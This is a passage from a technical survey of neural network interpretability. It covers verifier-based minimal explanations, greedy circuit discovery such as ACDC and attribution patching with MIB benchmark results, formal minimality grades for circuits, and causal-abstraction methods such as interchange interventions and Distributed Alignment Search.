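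Greedy deletion guarantees that no single feature in an explanation is superfluous, but the explanation can still be much larger than the smallest one. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest explanations had 4.0 features on average, while greedy deletion in order of sensitivity ended with 16.3. On one of the credit datasets, the two were almost equal, at 3.76 and 3.82.

Boumazouza and colleagues' own method, FAME, tries to avoid a fixed order by freeing many pixels at once. It bounds how much freeing each pixel could raise each rival class's score relative to the predicted class's. It then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping the sum of these bounds too small for any rival to overtake the predicted class. Testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that pass would be unsound, because freeing two pixels together may change the prediction even if freeing either one alone does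 not.

Finding the largest such set is NP-hard when there are more than two classes, so FAME chooses pixels greedily. It calculates what share of each rival's budget a pixel would use, and picks the pixel whose largest share is smallest. If two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, a pixel that uses 3 from each takes at most 30% of either budget, so FAME picks it before a pixel that uses 2 from the first and 8 from the second, which takes up to 40%. FAME recomputes the bounds after each batch.

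On a convolutional MNIST network, FAME found explanations of 122 pixels in 5.6 seconds on average. VeriX+, a leading tool that tests pixels with an exact solver, took 57 seconds and found explanations of 160 pixels. FAME's sets were smaller even though they could still contain unnecessary pixels. This is possible because VeriX+ only ensures that its sets are minimal for the order in which it tests the pixels. On a fully connected network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations were larger, averaging 333 pixels compared with 313 for VeriX+.

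### The reach of verifiers

All of these methods depend on a verifier that can settle queries in a reasonable time. When it can't, the search has to keep the feature being tested, so the explanation remains sufficient but may not be minimal.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested greedy search on an image classifier with about 230,000 activations, which is large for this field. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the search took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image. The explanations averaged 452 pixels for MNIST and 731 for CIFAR-10, over three images each. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it didn't show that any of these pixels was necessary.

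De Palma and colleagues propose instead putting a pixel into an "unknown" group when its query times out, and letting the pixels in this group vary in later queries. This gives the verifier more ways to change the prediction. For MNIST, it then found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average explanation, and the time fell to about an hour and a quarter. For CIFAR-10, it found them for 467 of 733 pixels in under two hours. Because these counterexamples can also change the unknown pixels, they don't prove that the explanation would fail without the pixel being tested. De Palma and colleagues argue that the counterexamples still indicate which pixels matter most. In one of their MNIST examples, the highlighted pixels suggest how the digit could turn into another.

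Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a small residual network, which has connections that skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They believe these are the first formal explanations for a network of this kind. But FAME's bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so more of the pixels in an explanation may be there only because the verifier couldn't prove them irrelevant. Merging neurons has the same weakness, since it replaces exact values with intervals. When the intervals are too wide, the search has to go back to the original network, and verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

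## Removing components until a small circuit remains

A list of pixels shows which inputs a prediction depends on, but not what the network does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a given behaviour. Many circuit searches also use greedy deletion, but they remove network components rather than pixels.

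### Patching

Researchers first represent the network as a graph. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers process each position separately. An edge means that one component's output feeds into another. Finer graphs have a node for every neuron.

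Later nodes need a value from each node, so researchers remove a node by patching it, which means overwriting its activation (the value it computes) with a substitute. The choice of substitute affects how important the node appears. Suppose a network outputs h1 + h2, where h1 equals the input and h2 is always 5. Setting h2 to zero shifts every output by 5, so h2 looks essential. Replacing it with its average over a dataset changes nothing, which better reflects that h2 carries no information about the input. But an average can also be a value the node never takes, as when a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 averages 5.

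Many researchers therefore take the substitute value from a run on a second, counterfactual input, so that each component at least gets a value it could really have. The choice of counterfactual then affects which components the search finds. One well-studied task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the search finds the components that favour "Mary" over a random name, which may differ from the ones that produce "Mary".

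### ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) observes that people who found circuits by hand had followed much the same routine. They chose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it, drew the model as a graph, and then patched its parts one after another. The paper automates the patching with a greedy algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

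One test case was GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model continues with a number above 17. In the counterfactual prompts the first year ends in 01, so they don't favour any particular ending. ACDC begins with the whole graph G as its current circuit H and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries the incoming edges one at a time, patching the edge with its counterfactual activation. It removes the edge for good if

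D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts. It measures how much the predicted probabilities of two models differ, and it is zero when the predictions are identical.

ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit for this task. However, Conmy and colleagues caution that the hand-made circuits may include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

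The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. If 30,000 removals each add 0.0001 to the divergence, the final circuit has a divergence of 3 and is a poor match. A small τ therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, and the final divergence has to be measured separately.

The results also depended heavily on the set-up. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from counterfactual inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. In another experiment, the order in which ACDC tried the edges changed the outcome. ACDC also tended to miss "negative" components, which make the correct answer less likely. Removing such a component improves performance, so a search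 that checks only for drops in performance will discard it even though the full model uses it. Measuring divergence from the full model's output instead of performance helped only at very small thresholds.

### Scores from gradients and learned masks

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests, which takes a lot of computation as models grow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses a graph with over 79,000 edges for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model by current standards.

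A faster approach, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every patch from a small, fixed number of runs. Let m be the measure of behaviour, a an activation and a′ its substitute. The estimate is:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) × (the gradient of m with respect to a)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as a changes, and a single backward pass computes it for all activations. The estimate is exact if m is a linear function of a, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose m = max(0, a − 0.5), and the patch changes a from 0 to 1. The true change in m is 0.5, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the component looks irrelevant.

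Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and the substitute. At 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 0.6. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applying the steps to the model's input takes about one run per step, while applying them to the activations takes about one run per step for each layer. Both versions then build the circuit from the edges with the best scores.

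Learned pruning considers many edges together. It assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the edge is patched, and trains these numbers to preserve the model's output while keeping their total small. It then rounds each number to decide whether the edge is in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an early version, subnetwork probing, and found it competitive with ACDC. But subnetwork probing could also find circuits that seemed good in a reset network, which lacked the trained behaviour, so it may be somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

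### Benchmarks for circuits

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. For a circuit C in a network N, they define:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A circuit with f = 1 has the same preference as the full model on average. Because f depends on the circuit's size, Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. Their circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1. If f were 0.9 at every size, the CMD would be 0.1.

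| CMD (lower is better) | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

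"Names" is the task with Mary and John. Integrated gradients on inputs did best on average across the benchmark, and exact patching and learned masks needed too much compute for the largest models. The comparison doesn't include ACDC. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, given that the gradient methods only approximate what it measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are patched together.

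*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team dropped edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the data, and chose among the rest by integer programming, an exact optimisation technique, instead of greedily. Its distances were within 0.03 of the best existing method's on every task it entered except multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Another team averaged the scores of several methods, including a learned mask that started from gradient scores. This lowered the distance on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04. The gains were small partly because the best methods' distances were already close to zero on the easier tasks.

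The benchmark's second score, the area under the curve for f, is higher for circuits that perform the task better. The averaging method reached 2.43 for GPT-2 Small on the names task. Averaged over sizes, its circuits favored the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. They may have left out components that work against the correct answer, which would make them useful for finding what helps the model but less accurate as descriptions of it.

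RelP, a more recent method, changes how gradients pass through the model and can replace integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it on MIB's circuits for Llama-3.1 and reports that it works well for edges between large components as well as for finer features.

A good score applies only to the prompts that define the task, and even a simple task may combine several mechanisms. Sun scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on additions for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. The edge rankings fell into about five groups. Additions with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number, a difference that a single "addition circuit" would hide. Swapping the numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

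### A fidelity test with proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to circuits, much as Katz and Bassan had done for sets of pixels. They separate the search from the test it relies on. The fidelity test Φ(C, G) is true if the circuit C agrees closely enough with the full network G. They use two versions of Φ that cover infinitely many cases, though Φ could also be a limit on the divergence over sampled prompts.

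The first, input robustness, requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's output for every input within a radius ε of some reference inputs, with the left-out components fixed at values such as zero. Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ.

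Sharing the input matters because computing a separate range for each output would lose the connection between them, as happened with the hidden units in the torque example. A verifier that tracks the shared input can prove a much tighter bound on the difference between the outputs.

The second version, patching robustness, concerns the components outside the circuit. The circuit runs on a fixed reference input x, while the left-out components take the activations they would have on another input z. The output must stay within δ of the network's output on x for every z in a chosen region. To check this, Hadad and colleagues feed x to the circuit and z to a copy of the full network, then use the copy's activations for the left-out components. With a third copy, the verifier can test both kinds of robustness at once.

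### Four grades of minimality

Passing Φ says nothing about size, since the full network always passes. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two yes-or-no inputs and six components:

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 XOR x2, so the network computes x2. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and Φ requires the circuit to give the right output for all four possible inputs.

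Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass this test. The grades narrow them down as follows:

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks fidelity | all six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks fidelity | v1, v2, v3 | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller part of it is faithful | v2, v4 | 5 |
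| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 | 1 |

When greedy deletion starts from the full network, it can remove v6 without changing the output. Removing v1 makes the output always 0, removing v2 or v3 makes it x1 XOR x2, and removing v4 or v5 makes it x1. These outputs are all wrong, with or without v6. So whatever order it tries the components in, greedy deletion removes v6 and stops at five, although v1 alone would be enough. Going over the components again doesn't help. To get any further, the search would have to remove v2 and v3 together, or v4 and v5 together, because each member of a pair cancels the other's effect.

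The five-component circuit is locally minimal, though Hadad and colleagues list it only as an example of quasi-minimality, a weaker property. Ordinary networks can have the same problem. In a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, the first two terms cancel, but removing either one alone changes the output for positive x. Greedy deletion therefore keeps all three terms, even though the last one alone gives the same output.

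A single pass of greedy deletion doesn't always produce even a locally minimal circuit, because a component that was needed early on may become removable later. Repeating the pass until nothing changes ensures local minimality, but the number of tests may grow with the square of the number of components.

A binary search needs far fewer tests, about six for 34 components, but guarantees only quasi-minimality. It puts the components in order and looks for a point where removing everything up to it preserves fidelity but removing one more component breaks it. On the toy network, if the order starts with v1, the search first tries removing v1, v2 and v3, then v1 alone. Both fail, so it returns all six components. In the reverse order, it first tries removing v6, v5 and v4, which works, and it eventually returns v1, v2 and v3. This circuit is smaller than the one greedy deletion finds, despite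 the weaker guarantee, because the binary search happened to remove a cancelling pair in one step.

### When greedy deletion reaches subset-minimality

Greedy deletion fails in the toy network because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, v1 is faithful by itself, but adding v2 makes the circuit compute x1 XOR x2. A test Φ is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful.

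If Φ is monotonic, one pass of greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, its current circuit without c still contained all of C′, so that circuit was faithful by monotonicity. The search would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

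The sufficient explanations in the last section were automatically monotonic, because fixing more pixels leaves fewer inputs to check. For circuits, monotonicity depends on the patches. Hadad and colleagues prove that Φ is monotonic if it tests input robustness and patching robustness together, the region that supplies the patches contains the whole input region, and the activations are "closed under concatenation". The last condition means that if some components can take their values from one input and others from another, a single input in the region could also produce that combination.

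The proof works because a left-out component may take any value it could have in the patching region, including the value it would have computed inside the circuit. The test for a small circuit therefore covers every case in the test for a larger one.

The condition on concatenation is very demanding. A neuron in the second layer is a function of the first layer, so if the first layer's values all come from one input, the neuron can't take a different value from another input. If all the neurons count as components, the condition, read literally, fails in any network with a later neuron that responds to the input, which would include the MNIST network in the experiments. The theorem doesn't establish that Φ is monotonic there, though it may be, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

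### Bounding the smallest size

A subset-minimal circuit can be larger than necessary, because the order of deletion matters for circuits as it did for pixels. Suppose a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains component a or both b and c. This test is monotonic, but if greedy deletion removes a first, it ends with b and c, even though a alone would be faithful.

Hadad and colleagues find smaller circuits using blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. When Φ is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full network breaks fidelity, so one test per group is enough. In this example, no single component is a blocking set, but {a, b} and {a, c} are. The smallest set that includes a member of each, called a minimum hitting set, is {a}, which is also the smallest faithful circuit.

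The algorithm tests groups of one component, then two, then three, and skips any group that contains a known blocking set. After each round it computes a minimum hitting set. If the hitting set passes Φ, it is a smallest possible circuit. If not, the search hasn't found all the blocking sets yet, but the size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, and the result of greedy deletion can be compared with it. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often do it quickly.

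The bound relies on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network breaks fidelity, so the algorithm would record five blocking sets of one component each. The smallest selection containing a component from each set is v1 to v5, which passes Φ. The algorithm would therefore report five components as the minimum, when the true minimum is one.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on 50 MNIST images, using a network with 34 neurons. The network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, so even at this small size it required thousands of verification queries per image. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound. Greedy deletion sometimes matched the bound exactly, and some hitting sets passed Φ. The binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits, and the blocking-set method was slowest. These results are consistent with monotonicity but test it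 only weakly, because a failure would show up only if one of the other searches happened to find a circuit below the bound.

### Proved and sampled circuits

The main experiments compare greedy deletion with two versions of Φ. One checks the circuit on a batch of three images from the same class, and the other proves input robustness around those images. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which detect small patterns across an image, for the other datasets. TaxiNet is a set of synthetic runway images, from which a network estimates a value for steering an aircraft on the ground. Sizes and times are averages:

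| | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Proved: size | Proved: robust | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The proved circuits had at most about three more components on average than the sampled ones. Finding a proved circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, compared to a fraction of a second for a sampled one. On MNIST, a proved circuit typically contained nearly all of the sampled circuit plus about four other neurons, so the proof mostly added components that sampling had not shown to be needed.

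The 100% figures follow from the method, because the search never removed a component without a proof. The low figures for sampled circuits are more informative, but they come from a weak baseline. The sampled search checked only the three original images, without altering them. It also kept removing components until the next removal would exceed the tolerance δ, so many of its circuits probably ended up so close to δ that a slight change in the image could make them exceed it. A search that also tried random or deliberately chosen alterations would probably have done better with little extra computation, though without a guarantee.

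The size of the gap also depends on what has to stay the same. In the table, the network's score for the correct class may shift by at most δ. Hadad and colleagues also tried a looser test on MNIST, which requires the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this test, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, but the proved circuits were more than twice as large, averaging 12.0 neurons compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones.

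Proved circuits get larger as the input region grows. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased their average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. None of the sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.05. For TaxiNet at a radius of 0.01, the proved circuits kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters, so although they were faithful, they barely simplified the network.

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found with zeros, circuits found with averages, and circuits for which the verifier checked the whole patching region:

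| | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Average: size | Average: robust | Proved: size | Proved: robust | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 100% | 176 s |

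The CIFAR-10 percentages for zeros and averages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, so the true figure for zeros could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%. The CIFAR-10 circuits also kept around 65 of the 72 filters, so this experiment provides little evidence about small circuits.

On MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, even though their test was stricter. Their patches came from images very close to the original, so the left-out neurons kept nearly their usual values, whereas zeros and averages disturb the network more. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every patch would equal the true activation, and even an empty circuit would pass. Consistent with this explanation, the proved circuits grew with the radius, averaging 11.3 neurons at 0.005, 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05.

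One run of the blocking-set experiment returned an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from their results. A component can therefore be missing from a circuit found this way because it hardly varies near the image, even if the network needs it to recognise the image. The counterfactual patches in ACDC are a harder test in this respect because they come from inputs where the behaviour is absent.

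### The size of networks that proofs can handle

All four networks are small. The one for MNIST has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 Small, which was small even for its time, has 117 million. The search on CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass over the 32,000 edges that ACDC examined in GPT-2 Small would take about 15 days. The queries would also be far harder than those for the CIFAR-10 network, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major open challenges for verification. For language models, researchers still have to rely on circuits tested on samples.

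## Searching for a causal model that the network implements

A circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, but not what those components compute. Researchers can also start from an algorithm they already understand, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps.

### Causal models and abstraction

A causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables. The loan system is a causal model if we write it as h = x2 OR x3 and f = x1 AND h. A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every neuron. An intervention, such as overwriting h in the earlier example, replaces a mechanism with a constant and recomputes the later variables.

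A small causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond to interventions in the same way under a stated alignment. The alignment assigns each high-level variable to a place in the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from the neurons there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a network that first compares two inputs, a1 and a2. One neuron computes max(0, a1 − a2) and another computes max(0, a2 − a1). Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The high-level variable "a1 equals a2" therefore corresponds to the pair of neurons and is true when they have the same value. The variable omits which input is larger, but this doesn't affect later neurons because they use only the pair's sum.

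Dropping a distinction that matters produces an error. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) consider a model of a forest that merges red deer and fallow deer into "deer". Merging them works only if a given number of deer has the same effect on everything else, whatever the mix of species. They compare the prediction from intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result with the prediction from simplifying first and then intervening. They define the error as the largest difference between the two predictions over all choices of variables.

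### Copying a value from one run into another

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain how to test such a claim, using the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes s = x + y and then s + z, and that some location L holds s.

The test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the values at L. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the recorded values. In the causal model, the same swap sets s to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so the model predicts 12. Neither input sums to 12, so if the network outputs 12, that is fairly specific evidence that L holds s.

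Circuit researchers patch components in the same way, but they usually measure how much the output changes, while the causal model predicts what it should change to. Other contents of L would give other outputs:

| What L really holds | Output for this pair | Agreement over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 100% |
| x alone | 9 | 10% |
| x + y + z | 15 | 10% |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6.7% |

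The last column assumes that every input is a digit from 0 to 9 and that the network adds correctly. It gives the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the network and the causal model agree after the swap) / (all pairs of base and source)

If L holds only x, for example, the network outputs the source's x plus the base's y and z. This matches the prediction only when the two inputs have the same y, which happens for a tenth of the pairs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA equals ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, since the swap then changes nothing.

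IIA is harder to interpret when there are few possible outputs. Suppose we test a location in the loan system for h, but the network doesn't use that location, so the swap never changes the decision. The causal model also predicts no change for 52 of the 64 pairs, because half of the bases have no income and the two inputs often have the same h. The location therefore gets an IIA of 81%. It gets 0% if we count only the 12 pairs for which the causal model predicts a change.

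A low score may mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or that it is right but the researcher looked in the wrong place in the network. Most methods therefore fix a hypothesis and search for its alignment, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Searching for the hypothesis itself is harder, and researchers have only recently begun to automate it.

### Trying sets of neurons

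The 2021 study tested BERT, an early transformer, on pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to determine whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's creators had labelled the pairs with a tree-structured algorithm that compares words, then the phrases they form. Geiger and colleagues asked whether BERT computes the same intermediate results. They tested each result separately, using a causal model with that result as its only intermediate variable.

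Trying every location in the network was infeasible, so they considered only the activations above the relevant words and a few special markers. For each location, they took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network had classified correctly and performed all one million swaps between them. They connected two examples if swaps in both directions gave the answer the causal model predicted, then looked for the largest clique, a group in which every example is connected to every other. The causal model therefore correctly predicts every swap within a clique.

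Almost every intermediate variable had a sizeable clique at some location in BERT. The cliques were much smaller in an LSTM, an older kind of network, which answered 46% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88% for BERT. For the relation between the two object phrases ("bread" and "bread" in the example), the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective's position in the first sentence.

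They also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a variable from the activations. The probes could read the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested, but changing it through interventions had the predicted effect at only a few, so information can be present at a location without the network using it there.

### Learning directions by gradient descent

A search over sets of neurons fails if the network spreads each variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes p AND q for inputs of 0 or 1:

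h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

answer "yes" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

Suppose we align p with h1. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying p from the source should change the answer to "yes". But h1 is 0.60 in the source run and h2 is 0.94 in the base run, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs, so the wrong alignment still has an IIA of 94%.

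The two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 = p and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 = q. If we swap the first combination instead of h1, all 16 pairs agree.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns such rotations. For each base and source, it rotates both sets of activations with a matrix R, replaces the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. DAS compares the output with the causal model's prediction and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network and the causal model unchanged. R must be invertible so that DAS can return to the original neurons, but it doesn't have to be a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general version, which also leaves some coordinates for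 activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm computes "w equals x" and "y equals z" and then compares the results. For the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, they found:

| Alignment of the two equalities | IIA |
|---|---|
| DAS, 1 direction per variable | 0.88 |
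| DAS, 2 directions per variable | 0.97 |
| DAS, 8 directions per variable | 1.00 |
| Best set of neurons near a DAS solution | 0.73 |
| Best result from trying windows of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 |

A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored no better than chance, which is about 0.5. All these scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the data used to learn the rotation and each DAS figure is the best of three runs.

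DAS also found a perfect alignment in a BERT model trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The causal model had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. But by applying a second rotation to the directions for the first variable, the researchers could isolate the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The directions apparently stored the two words, and a later part of the network could work out the relation between them. In the equality network, the same test scored only 0.51, so that network does seem to store the equality. An IIA of 100% therefore shows that a place can serve as the variable, but the network may not have computed the variable by that point.

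As a further check, they ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. This was an early sign that flexible alignments can fit too much, a problem discussed later.

### Discrete and gradient search

The number of possible alignments grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With two variables, each neuron can belong to one of them or to neither, which gives 3^16, or about 43 million, alignments for 16 neurons. BERT has 768 neurons per layer. Discrete searches therefore test a short list of alignments chosen in advance, and can find only the best one on that list. In the equality experiment, a search over windows of neighbouring neurons missed a better set that was found with the help of DAS.

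DAS searches a continuous space of rotations, which includes every set of neurons as a special case. A rotation of 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable angles, and gradient descent changes all of them together, which makes large searches practical. The search can still get stuck in a poor solution, so a low score doesn't prove that no good alignment exists.

A person fixes the number of variables in the causal model before either search begins. In a discrete search, simplicity depends on the size of the sets on the list. In DAS, it depends on the number of directions per variable, which the user also chooses. The training objective rewards only agreement, so it does not favor using fewer directions than the user allows. In the equality network, one direction per variable is enough at a threshold of τ = 0.85, but only the largest size tested, eight directions per variable, reached τ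 = 1. At that size, the two variables fill all 16 dimensions of the layer, so the alignment no longer excludes any part of the layer as irrelevant.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes the need to choose this number by hand. Its method, Boundless DAS, learns both the rotation and the boundaries between the coordinates it swaps and those it leaves alone. The boundaries are soft during training, so a coordinate can be partly swapped and gradient descent can gradually adjust how many are swapped. This made it practical to apply the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

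### Hypotheses that hold for some inputs

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong for all inputs, or that it is right for some and badly wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They start from an existing alignment, keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions succeed, as in the 2021 study.

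Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, and a single failed swap can break up an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Their greedy search starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most connections. At each step, it adds the input that leaves the group most densely connected, stopping when the share of connected pairs would fall below 98%. They call the largest group found a bucket, remove it, and search again among the remaining inputs.

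They first tested the method on GPT-2 Small, trained to compute (a AND b) OR c, where a, b and c are comparisons between input symbols. They deliberately started with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a place with an IIA of about 0.78. This is close to the 0.81 we'd expect from a direction that held only c, if the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time. The buckets support the interpretation that DAS found such a direction. In one bucket, "a AND b" was always false, so the answer was c. In the other, it was always true, so the answer was always "yes" and the swaps there tested very little.

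Li and colleagues then added "*a* AND *b*" to the hypothesis as a variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it, and an imperfect one in an earlier layer. Repeating the procedure on the imperfect alignment revealed *a* as a separate part. They conclude that the network computes (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* rather than the equivalent formula (*a* OR *c*) AND (*b* OR *c*). The hypothesis gains a variable only when a failure shows that one is needed, which helps keep it small. But a person still has to recognise what separates the buckets, which was easy here because the researchers already knew *a*, *b* and *c*.

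Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. A prompt listed ten people filling different containers with different liquids and then asked, for example, who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer from the position of the relevant sentence in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The main bucket mostly contained questions about the first three sentences and the last one, which matches a pattern other researchers had already found by hand.

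To test whether the buckets generalized to new prompts, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a prompt's bucket. The IIA was 90% among prompts that a classifier based on sentence position assigned to the main bucket, and 98% when the classifier used features extracted from the model's activations. New prompts are needed because each bucket consists of inputs chosen for their successful swaps, so the IIA on those same inputs will be high. A fair estimate requires new inputs and preferably a confidence bound.

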